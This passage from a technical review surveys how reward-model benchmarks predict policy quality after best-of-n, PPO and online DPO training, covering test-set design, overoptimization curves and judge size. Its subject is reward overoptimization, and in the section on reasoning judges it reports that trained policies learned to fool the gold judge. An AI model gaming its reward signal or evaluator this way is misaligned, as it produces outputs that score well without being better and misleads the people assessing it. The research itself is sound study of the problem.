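The experiment's design may also hide some of the benefit of testing with the policy's responses. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model worse in general, but they don't make it misjudge a particular language model's writing. A reward model from another developer might overrate a habit that is common in the policy's responses and rare elsewhere. That error would show up only in a test with those responses, so the table is weak evidence against using them to test independently trained reward models.

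Kim and colleagues found that a math test predicted overoptimization clearly better when its wrong solutions came from a mix of models. They compared 16 ways of building the test by how well the scores of 14 reward models predicted their degree of overoptimization, measured by r², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy and answer correctness as the standard, r² was 0.497 when all wrong solutions came from Gemma2-27B, 0.683 when they came from Qwen1.5-7B, and 0.820 when they came from randomly chosen models. In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results, the original RewardBench responses, which come from several models, also did better than responses from any single source.

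Mixing sources isn't enough if the better and worse responses differ in some obvious way unrelated to quality. The correct solutions in RewardBench's math section are human-written and average 219 tokens (words or parts of words). Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite them as step-by-step solutions, which averaged 407 tokens. When both versions were paired with wrong solutions from random models, r² was 0.252 for the human-written solutions and 0.820 for the rewritten ones.

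RewardBench itself pairs the short human solutions with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through RLHF and tended to be wordy. This combination gave an r² of only 0.032. A reward model could do well on such a test by scoring shorter answers higher, whether or not their mathematics was correct. Wen and colleagues balanced response lengths in their training data, so their reward models probably relied less on length. This may be why RewardBench's responses worked better in their experiments.

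### How good the two responses should be

The four language models in Wen and colleagues' comparison probably differ in response quality as well as style. To examine quality directly, Wen and colleagues collected several responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and divided the ranking into bins, such as ranks 5 to 10. They then built test pairs from different combinations of bins, taking the better response from one bin and the worse response from another.

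Accuracy predicted NDR better for best-of-n when measured on pairs of a middle-ranking and a lower-ranking response, and better for PPO when measured on pairs of a high-ranking and a middle-ranking response. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes more aggressively, so its responses end up near the top of the gold ranking and the proxy has to be accurate there. Best-of-n optimizes less, so they expect errors among middle-ranking responses to matter more.

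The explanation makes sense for PPO but is less convincing for best-of-n when n is this large. If errors were random noise, best-of-1,280 with an 80% accurate proxy would return responses about 2.7 standard deviations above the average gold reward, a level that only 0.4% of responses reach. Best-of-n may instead lose the most gold reward when it returns a bad response that the proxy overrates, and pairs that include a low-ranking response are the ones that reveal such errors. Repeating the experiment with smaller values of n would help to decide between the two explanations. If Wen and colleagues are right, the most informative bins should move down the ranking as n falls.

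The choice of bins also changes how far apart the two responses' gold rewards are, which affects accuracy even if the noise is the same everywhere. A proxy whose noise has the same standard deviation as the gold reward orders 64% of pairs correctly when their gold rewards differ by 0.5 standard deviations, and 98% when they differ by 3. The table compares this proxy with one that has half as much noise. The last column gives the number of test pairs needed for the difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error, if the two proxies' errors are independent.

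| Gap in gold reward (standard deviations) | Accuracy, noisier proxy | Accuracy, better proxy | Pairs needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% | about 2,500 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 76% | about 110 |
| 1 | 76% | 92% | about 40 |
| 1.5 | 86% | 98% | about 35 |
| 3 | 98% | 100% | about 230 |

Both proxies do little better than chance on very close pairs, and both rank very unequal pairs easily. A benchmark that pairs excellent answers with terrible ones would therefore make the noisier proxy look almost perfect, although its NDR in this example is 0.71, compared with 0.89 for the better proxy. Close pairs also have the drawback that human labelers often disagree about them.

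### More responses per prompt

Two responses to a prompt make one pair, but five make ten. Wen and colleagues tried nine ways of scoring a reward model on five responses per prompt and compared them with ordinary accuracy on one pair per prompt. These are some of the Spearman correlations with NDR:

| Test score | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
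| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| ξ correlation | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

The gains are small, at most 0.042 for best-of-n and 0.046 for PPO. Using all ten pairs for accuracy reduced the variation between test sets by more than half, so the main benefit of the extra responses may be a more precise measurement.

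The best-of-5 score is the NDR for n = 5. If the gold rewards of the five responses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average is 2 and the maximum is 4, so a proxy that picks the response worth 3 scores (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. This score predicted best-of-1,280 no better than the Kendall correlation did, even though it is itself a small-scale version of best-of-n. It also requires the size of the gold rewards, which human comparisons don't provide.

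The ξ correlation had the highest values in the table, but it has a serious weakness. To calculate it, one lists the responses from lowest to highest gold reward and adds up the jumps in proxy rank R between neighbours:

ξ = 1 − 3 Σ|Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ| / (N² − 1).

With five responses in perfect order, the proxy ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the jumps add up to 4, and ξ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5, the highest possible value. But if the proxy ranks them backwards, the jumps also add up to 4 and ξ is again 0.5. This did no harm in Wen and colleagues' experiment, presumably because none of their reward models was bad enough to reverse the ranking. A public benchmark should use the Kendall correlation or accuracy instead, because both would reveal a reversed ranking and ξ's lead is well within the variation between test sets.

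Calibration error measures whether a reward model is right as often as its score gaps imply under the Bradley-Terry model. It hardly correlated with NDR. This makes sense for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the calibration but not the choice of response.

Extra responses help only if the test compares responses to the same prompt. A judge might give every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard question a 4. Its scores would track average answer quality across questions quite well, but best-of-n couldn't use them to choose between answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns of this kind of problem with language models used as judges. Its experiments cover best-of-n selection but not training.

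The extra responses should also differ in substance. In Kim and colleagues' math tests, pairing each correct solution with three restyled versions of one wrong solution gave an r² of 0.214. With three wrong solutions from random models, r² was 0.915, and with nine it was 0.936.

These figures come from a strict score that counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model ranks the correct solution above every wrong one. If it ranks the correct solution above eight of nine wrong ones, the strict score for that prompt is zero, while the average over pairs is 89%. The strict score resembles best-of-n, where one overrated wrong answer is enough to make the selection wrong. The score predicted PPO results less well, which Kim and colleagues attribute to PPO needing a stable learning signal more than a strictly correct ranking.

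They also found that the tests that best predicted overoptimization were not the best at predicting PPO results. One test had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. They therefore advise against tuning a benchmark to overoptimization alone. With 16 test designs and only 14 reward models, the top design's lead may also be partly due to chance.

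Kim and colleagues then used three good and three bad responses per prompt to test nine reward models on code and safety. For code, the results predicted best-of-16 performance better than the public benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, the Spearman correlation exceeded 0.6, although r² was not significant.

### More responses or more prompts?

Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two requires more responses in total, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same number of responses. With 5,000 responses, a designer could cover 2,500 prompts with two responses each, which gives 2,500 pairs, or 1,000 prompts with five each, which gives 10,000 pairs. In their experiments, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, including when they used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the initial policy.

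The advantage shrank as the test sets grew. RewardBench has 2,733 prompts with two responses each, or about 5,500 responses, and adding more beyond that number raised the correlation only slightly as it approached a ceiling. This is expected, since a larger test measures accuracy more precisely but can't separate reward models that have the same accuracy but different regret.

Human labelers take time for every comparison, so the number of comparisons may reflect labeling effort better than the number of responses. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy labelers with the Bradley-Terry model and a noise scale of 0.5. Such a labeler chooses the better response 73% of the time if the gold rewards differ by 0.5 and 88% of the time if they differ by 1. A sorting algorithm used these choices to rank the responses to each prompt.

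Measured this way, extra responses offer much less of an advantage. An efficient method can sort five responses with at most seven comparisons, so 7,000 comparisons are enough for 7,000 prompts with two responses or 1,000 prompts with five. The five-response design still yields 10,000 ordered pairs, but the algorithm infers many of them, and one mistaken choice can misplace a response relative to several others.

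For best-of-n, more responses per prompt still helped at the same labeling budget, but when the budget was small, the benefit shrank quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO, more responses gave no significant advantage. Wen and colleagues' conference slides leave out the PPO result and call extra responses more effective than extra prompts at a fixed budget.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

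If two reward models order a pair the same way, labeling that pair can't show which of them is more accurate. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore propose labeling only the pairs on which reward models disagree most. They sampled 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and scored all the responses with ten reward models. After rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, they calculated the discrepancy between reward models A and B on responses y₁ and y₂:

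|[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|.

For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they selected the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy between the two models' score differences. If A scores y₁ higher than y₂ by 0.6 and B scores it lower by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. This left 450 response pairs for the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge, instead of the 10,000 that the responses could form. A judgement counts as a win for one reward model over the other only if the first agrees with it and the second doesn't. A Bradley-Terry model turns these wins into a ranking of the reward models.

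The ranking stayed nearly the same across five runs with different prompts and language models, while rankings from random pairs varied more. This is unsurprising because if two reward models agree on 80% of pairs, only about two of ten random pairs can separate them. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 selected pairs.

The ranking differed substantially from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than on RewardBench 2 and came last, agreeing with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. This doesn't mean the model is usually wrong, because one of the two reward models must be wrong in almost every selected pair, so the ten agreement rates average 50% however good the models are.

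Luo and colleagues didn't optimize any policies, so nobody knows whether their ranking predicts regret better than ordinary accuracy does. They fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 selected pairs, which raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%. This suggests the pairs are useful for training, but the score measures accuracy, not regret.

There are reasons to expect either result. Optimization favours responses that a proxy overrates, and a large disagreement suggests that at least one reward model has misjudged a response badly. But the rescaling could distort the comparison. Suppose all of A's scores lie between 0 and 10, except one at −90. Rescaling squeezes the other scores into 0.9 to 1, so A's gaps almost never exceed 0.1. The pairs with the largest discrepancies will then mostly be ones that B separates widely and A hardly separates. B is likely to be right more often on those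 pairs, even if A is just as accurate overall.

A random sample of disagreements avoids this problem and still requires fewer labels. If A and B disagree on 12% of pairs and A is right on two thirds of those, A's accuracy is 12% × (2/3 − 1/3) = 4 percentage points higher than B's, regardless of the labels on the other 88%.

### Building a test set

The prompts deserve the most attention, at least for best-of-n, where matching them had a larger effect than any other choice. A designer should sample them from the intended use and publish accuracy by category, so that developers with a different mix of prompts can reweight it. Each category needs enough prompts to give a reliable accuracy estimate on its own.

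The safest choice is to draw responses from several language models, including the policy. Including the policy's responses helps the test catch errors that the reward model makes only on the policy's writing, though Wen and colleagues' results don't show that they are necessary. The better and worse responses should be similar in length and format, and most pairs should differ moderately in quality. A designer who expects developers to use best-of-n can spend part of the labeling budget on three to five responses per prompt. For PPO, two responses per prompt seem to work as well as more, and the savings can pay for a wider range of prompts.

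A synthetic gold reward also lets a designer try out a test before paying for human labels. The designer can run best-of-n with several independently trained reward models, label candidate test sets with the gold reward, and check which test set best predicts the resulting NDRs. The designer should hold out some reward models from this comparison and use them afterward to check whether the chosen test set also works for models that weren't used to select it.

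## Experiments in which a larger model is the gold reward

In most of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward and its proxies were the same size and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong. Other researchers have instead trained small proxies on labels from a much larger gold model.

Gao and colleagues introduced this design to study overoptimization. They found simple formulas for how a policy's gold reward rises and then falls, and showed that larger proxy reward models and more training data lead to a higher gold reward. Raychev and colleagues later used it to test whether the more accurate of two reward models trains the better policy, and found that it didn't in seven of eight comparisons.

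### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, as the gold reward. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.

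They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. They set the initial policy's average gold reward to 0 and used the standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R(d) is the average gold reward at that distance. The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly it then declines. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

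The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.0.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at n = 100 still gets 94% of the best possible result with one-fourteenth as many responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted those up to n = 60,000.

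For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is about 1.5, at d = 7.4 and a KL divergence of 55. Best-of-n would need more than 10²⁴ responses to reach that divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. The formula can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

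### What size and data change

Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in β can raise the peak a lot. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak from 1.5 to 3.0.

More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, while training once on four times as many did.

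Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the policy and the KL penalty. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The penalty acted like early stopping, since it limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues came closest to testing whether accuracy predicts regret when they compared proxies of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this under best-of-1,000. But this is a favourable case for a test, because all the proxies came from one model family and learned from the same gold model. They were studying overoptimization, so they didn't check whether benchmark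 scores predict policy regret.

They also found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one four years later, in which the highest gold reward a policy can reach grows with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, M comparisons can reveal something about at most 2M responses, and the best of m normally distributed responses is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. This leads to an upper limit on the gain in gold reward:

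gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and p is the share of known responses that are relevant to a new prompt. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 2.9 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, so developers with more data can optimize harder before the limit stops rising.

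In Aouad and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to distinguish between them. The square root fitted better for larger proxies. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with datasets ranging from 600 comparisons from two prompts to 300,000 from 1,000 prompts, so the benefit of larger datasets may come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons.

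Combining several proxies is another way to limit overoptimization. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same labels with different random seeds and optimized the lowest of the five scores. Under best-of-n, this prevented overoptimization and improved the final gold reward by roughly 30% over a single proxy, or 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. If one proxy scores a response too high, the other four may not. Regret therefore depends partly on whether the proxies make the same mistakes, which their individual accuracies don't measure.

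Developers can also retrain the proxy as the policy changes. If they do so in k rounds of equal length, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gold reward of βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same. Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining with a gold model and found that overoptimization shrank, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

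### Judges that choose between two stories

Raychev and colleagues applied the design to creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Their reward models are generative, meaning language models that read a prompt and two stories and then write which story is better.

Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 of the Reddit story pairs in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). The judge then labeled about 22,000 other pairs for the proxies, which had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters.

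The experiments included two kinds of proxy at each size. Direct judges, which state their choice immediately, learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates the correct answers. Reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before choosing, learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward for matching the gold judge's choice.

Raychev and colleagues tested reasoning and non-reasoning judges on 1,000 pairs of human-written stories with gold labels. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. Training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%.

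### Online DPO

Because these judges only choose between two stories, Raychev and colleagues trained their policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no scores. DPO treats the policy itself as a kind of reward model. Write π for the policy in training and π_ref for a frozen reference policy, usually a copy of the initial policy. The implied score of response y to prompt x is

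s(y) = β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

A response has a positive score if training has made it more probable and a negative one if training has made it less probable. (This β is a setting that the experimenter chooses, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves.) If the judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)),

which is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model. Lowering it makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other one.

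Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training multiplies the probability of the preferred story by e³⁰ and that of the other story by e⁻²⁰. Such large factors are possible because a story contains many words, each with its own probability. With β = 0.02, the scores become 0.6 and −0.4, and the loss falls to 0.31. A smaller β requires larger changes in probability to reach the same loss, so it lets the policy move further from the initial one.

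Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs, which may look less and less like what the policy writes. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new pairs during training and a judge labels them, which reduces this mismatch (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026). Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this approach with an AI judge in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*.

In Raychev and colleagues' version, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt. The proxy compared them in both orders, because a judge might favour whichever story comes first. Training excluded any pair with contradictory verdicts. The policies had 0.6, 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

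Overoptimization also happens in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward.

### Elo ratings

Raychev and colleagues ranked the policies by a tournament. They saved stories from each policy every ten training steps, had the gold judge compare them, and turned the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two policies have ratings R_A and R_B, the first should win with probability

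P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit, in which one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from separate tournaments aren't comparable.

### The more accurate judges usually trained worse policies

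Raychev and colleagues compared direct and reasoning judges in eight settings. Within each setting, both judges were the same size and trained policies of the same size. The gap in this table is the highest gold rating of the policy trained by the direct judge minus the highest gold rating of the policy trained by the reasoning judge. The last column converts this gap to a win rate.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo | 95% interval | Win rate of the direct judge's policy |
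|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The direct judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, although the reasoning judge was more accurate on the test in all eight. The mean gap was 126 Elo, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero.

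The intervals are too narrow because they come from resampling the recorded comparisons between stories, which leaves out random variation between training runs. The eight settings also aren't independent, because four of them use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges. Even if each setting were an independent coin toss, a split of at least seven to one in either direction would occur 7% of the time. The evidence that direct judges are better under this gold judge is therefore fairly good but not conclusive.

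Peak ratings may understate the difference for a developer, who can't use the gold judge to decide when to stop training. From their peak to the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 Elo with direct judges and 130 with reasoning judges, so the average gap at the end was close to 200. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

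Accuracy was still a useful guide to larger differences. Policies trained by 4-billion-parameter judges that had not learned from gold labels peaked at 476 with the direct judge and 542 with the reasoning judge. The judges trained on gold labels were much more accurate, and their policies peaked at 961 and 803, respectively. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' results, in which accuracy predicted regret better when the proxies varied widely in quality.

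Part of the explanation may be that the judges were tested on human-written stories but had to compare the policy's stories during training. The two kinds of judge may also have made different mistakes. When a verdict is wrong, DPO raises the probability of the worse story relative to the better one, and Raychev and colleagues point out that the effect on the policy varies from pair to pair.

### Reasoning or training method?

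The direct and reasoning judges differed in how they learned as well as in how they answered, so comparing them can't show that reasoning itself was harmful. Another of Raychev and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints of the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its accuracy was 79.2% after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy.

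The difference in accuracy is probably real. If the two versions disagreed on 10% of the 1,000 test pairs, for example, the 3.1-point gap would be about three times its standard error. The difference between the policies is less certain, since it could come from randomness in training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result for reasoning judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained proxies of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to score each response from 0 to 9. They then trained policies with GRPO. The table shows how well some of these proxies agreed with the gold judge on a test set, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

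| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | fell as training continued |
| 14B, direct, with grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | fell as training continued |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | kept rising |
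| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge's reasoning first | 89.3 | kept rising |

Agreement on the test was also a poor guide to how the policies turned out. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges had almost the same agreement, but their policies ended up very different. The direct judge with grading criteria had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still overoptimized. The rising gold scores don't necessarily mean better writing, because the policies had learned to fool the gold judge.

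The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and the judges that Liu and colleagues trained this way also failed. The important difference may be whether a judge has learned to reason as the gold judge does. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gives no reasoning, so their proxies had none to imitate.

A proxy may also do best when it works the same way as the gold judge. In one study the gold judge and the successful proxies all answered directly, and in the other they all reasoned first. Proxies that resemble the gold judge may share its mistakes, so a policy trained on them could earn a higher gold rating without writing better stories. A small check with a second judge in Raychev and colleagues' study was inconclusive. A better test would train direct and reasoning proxies by the same method and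 compare them under both kinds of gold judge.

### Judges larger than the policy

A reward model can be useful even if it is larger than the policy it trains. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with direct judges of different sizes. Its gold rating peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. The difference between the lowest and highest ratings corresponds to winning 79% of comparisons.

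Doubling the size of the policy gave a peak of 1,736 with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and using the largest judge instead helped almost as much. A larger judge is attractive to developers because they need it only during training, while a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly higher peak (1,507) than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,451).

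Raychev and colleagues estimated the gain from doubling the size of the policy or the judge, using all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type. With direct judges, doubling the judge added about 136 Elo and doubling the policy added about 176, measured by the average of each run's five best ratings. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge added 116 and doubling the policy added 119. These estimates come from fitting six parameters to only 16 results, so they are rough and may not hold for other sizes.

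Larger policies also peaked earlier with a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results can both hold if a larger policy moves further from its starting point in each step.

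Stronger restraint didn't help in these experiments. When Raychev and colleagues varied β in online DPO with a direct judge, the gold rating peaked at about 378 with the strongest restraint they tried (β = 0.1) and 1,122 with the weakest (β = 0.002). The policies probably hadn't moved far enough for overoptimization to outweigh the benefits of further training.

Raychev and colleagues didn't train a policy on the gold judge's own choices, so their ratings can't be used to tell whether a smaller or a larger policy had less regret. Suppose training on those choices would bring a 4-billion-parameter policy to a rating of 1,750 and an 8-billion-parameter one to 2,200. The smaller policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge would then have a regret of only 31 points, while the larger policy with the 4-billion-parameter judge would have a regret of 464, even though its rating is higher.

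## Policy-gradient training: theory and tests with independently trained reward models

A proxy that ranks every response as the gold reward does works just as well as the gold reward for best-of-n sampling. In policy-gradient training, the same proxy can be much worse, because the size of its score gaps affects how fast the policy learns. A proxy that makes mistakes can also train a better policy than the gold reward does in the same number of steps. These effects may help explain why accuracy barely helped in choosing among 13 public reward models.

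### Accurate scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often, and A is better. One proxy scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both proxies are 100% accurate because both rank A above B. But A scores 0.5 above the average with the first proxy and 0.01 above it with the second, so the second proxy makes each policy-gradient update 50 times smaller. If the policy has one adjustable number per response and the learning rate is 0.1, raising A's probability to 90% takes about 66 updates with the first proxy and about 3,300 with the second.

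In this simple kind of policy, the reward variance limits the size of the gradient. The reward variance is the average squared difference between a response's score and the policy's average score for the same prompt. It is 0.25 for the wide gap and 0.0001 for the narrow one. The squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²(r(y) − V)², where V is the average score. Because no probability exceeds 1, this is at most Σ π(y)(r(y) − V)², the reward variance.

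In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a related result for language models in general. Let v be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The training time t that the policy needs to gain a given amount of reward satisfies

t ≥ C · v^(−1/3).

The limit applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy's score. C depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how much the model's outputs change when its weights change. Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value raises the minimum time tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and it gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

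For a policy with one adjustable number per response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate proxy can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast. For example, with 100 possible responses, an inaccurate proxy might give the best response a much higher score than the others but rank the other 99 in reverse order. It would order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 2%, but training with it would quickly move the policy to the best response.

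Multiplying the narrow-gap proxy's scores by 50 would fix the two-response example. But putting every reward model on a common scale is not always enough, because much of the variation in a model's scores may be between prompts. Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward model so that its scores on 5,000 responses to 500 prompts had a variance of 1. The gold reward, ArmoRM, then had an average variance of only 0.256 within a prompt. About three quarters of the variation in its scores came from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy learn which response to write. Scaling the scores up further also amplifies the noise in gradients that the optimizer estimates from a few samples.

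The choice of algorithm also affects how much weight each question gets. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, RLOO's update is proportional to p(1 − p) and GRPO's to √(p(1 − p)), according to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). Under RLOO, a question with a 1% success rate therefore gets about 4% as much weight as one with a 50% success rate, compared with about 20% under GRPO. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) uses a similar result to argue that the most informative training prompts are those the policy answers correctly half the time.

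GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so it should also correct for a proxy that gives all responses to a prompt nearly equal scores. This doesn't work when nearly every sampled response gets exactly the same score.

### Does reward variance predict the gain?

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained five proxies on pairs labeled by ArmoRM, varying how many of the pairs came from the initial policy rather than from UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy was the gold reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking unchanged.

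| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For roughly the first pass through the data, one of the five trained proxies worked better than the gold reward itself, which had lower variance than all five. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence, so accuracy still has value when the policy trains for longer.

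The experiment had three variations, all with a smaller Pythia model. These are the Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward after half a pass through the training prompts:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
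| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |

Reward variance predicted gains best in the main experiment, but this result depends heavily on the artificial proxy. The five trained proxies have the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so both measures predict their gains equally well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.6 implied by the published correlations. Accuracy falls behind only because the sixth proxy, the artificial one, ranks first by accuracy and last by variance by design. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly, but not that developers often have this problem.

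Each correlation also comes from only six reward models, and two unrelated rankings of six models would often correlate at 0.4 or more. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses, which other language models wrote, had a negative correlation in all four experiments, which was the most consistent result.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

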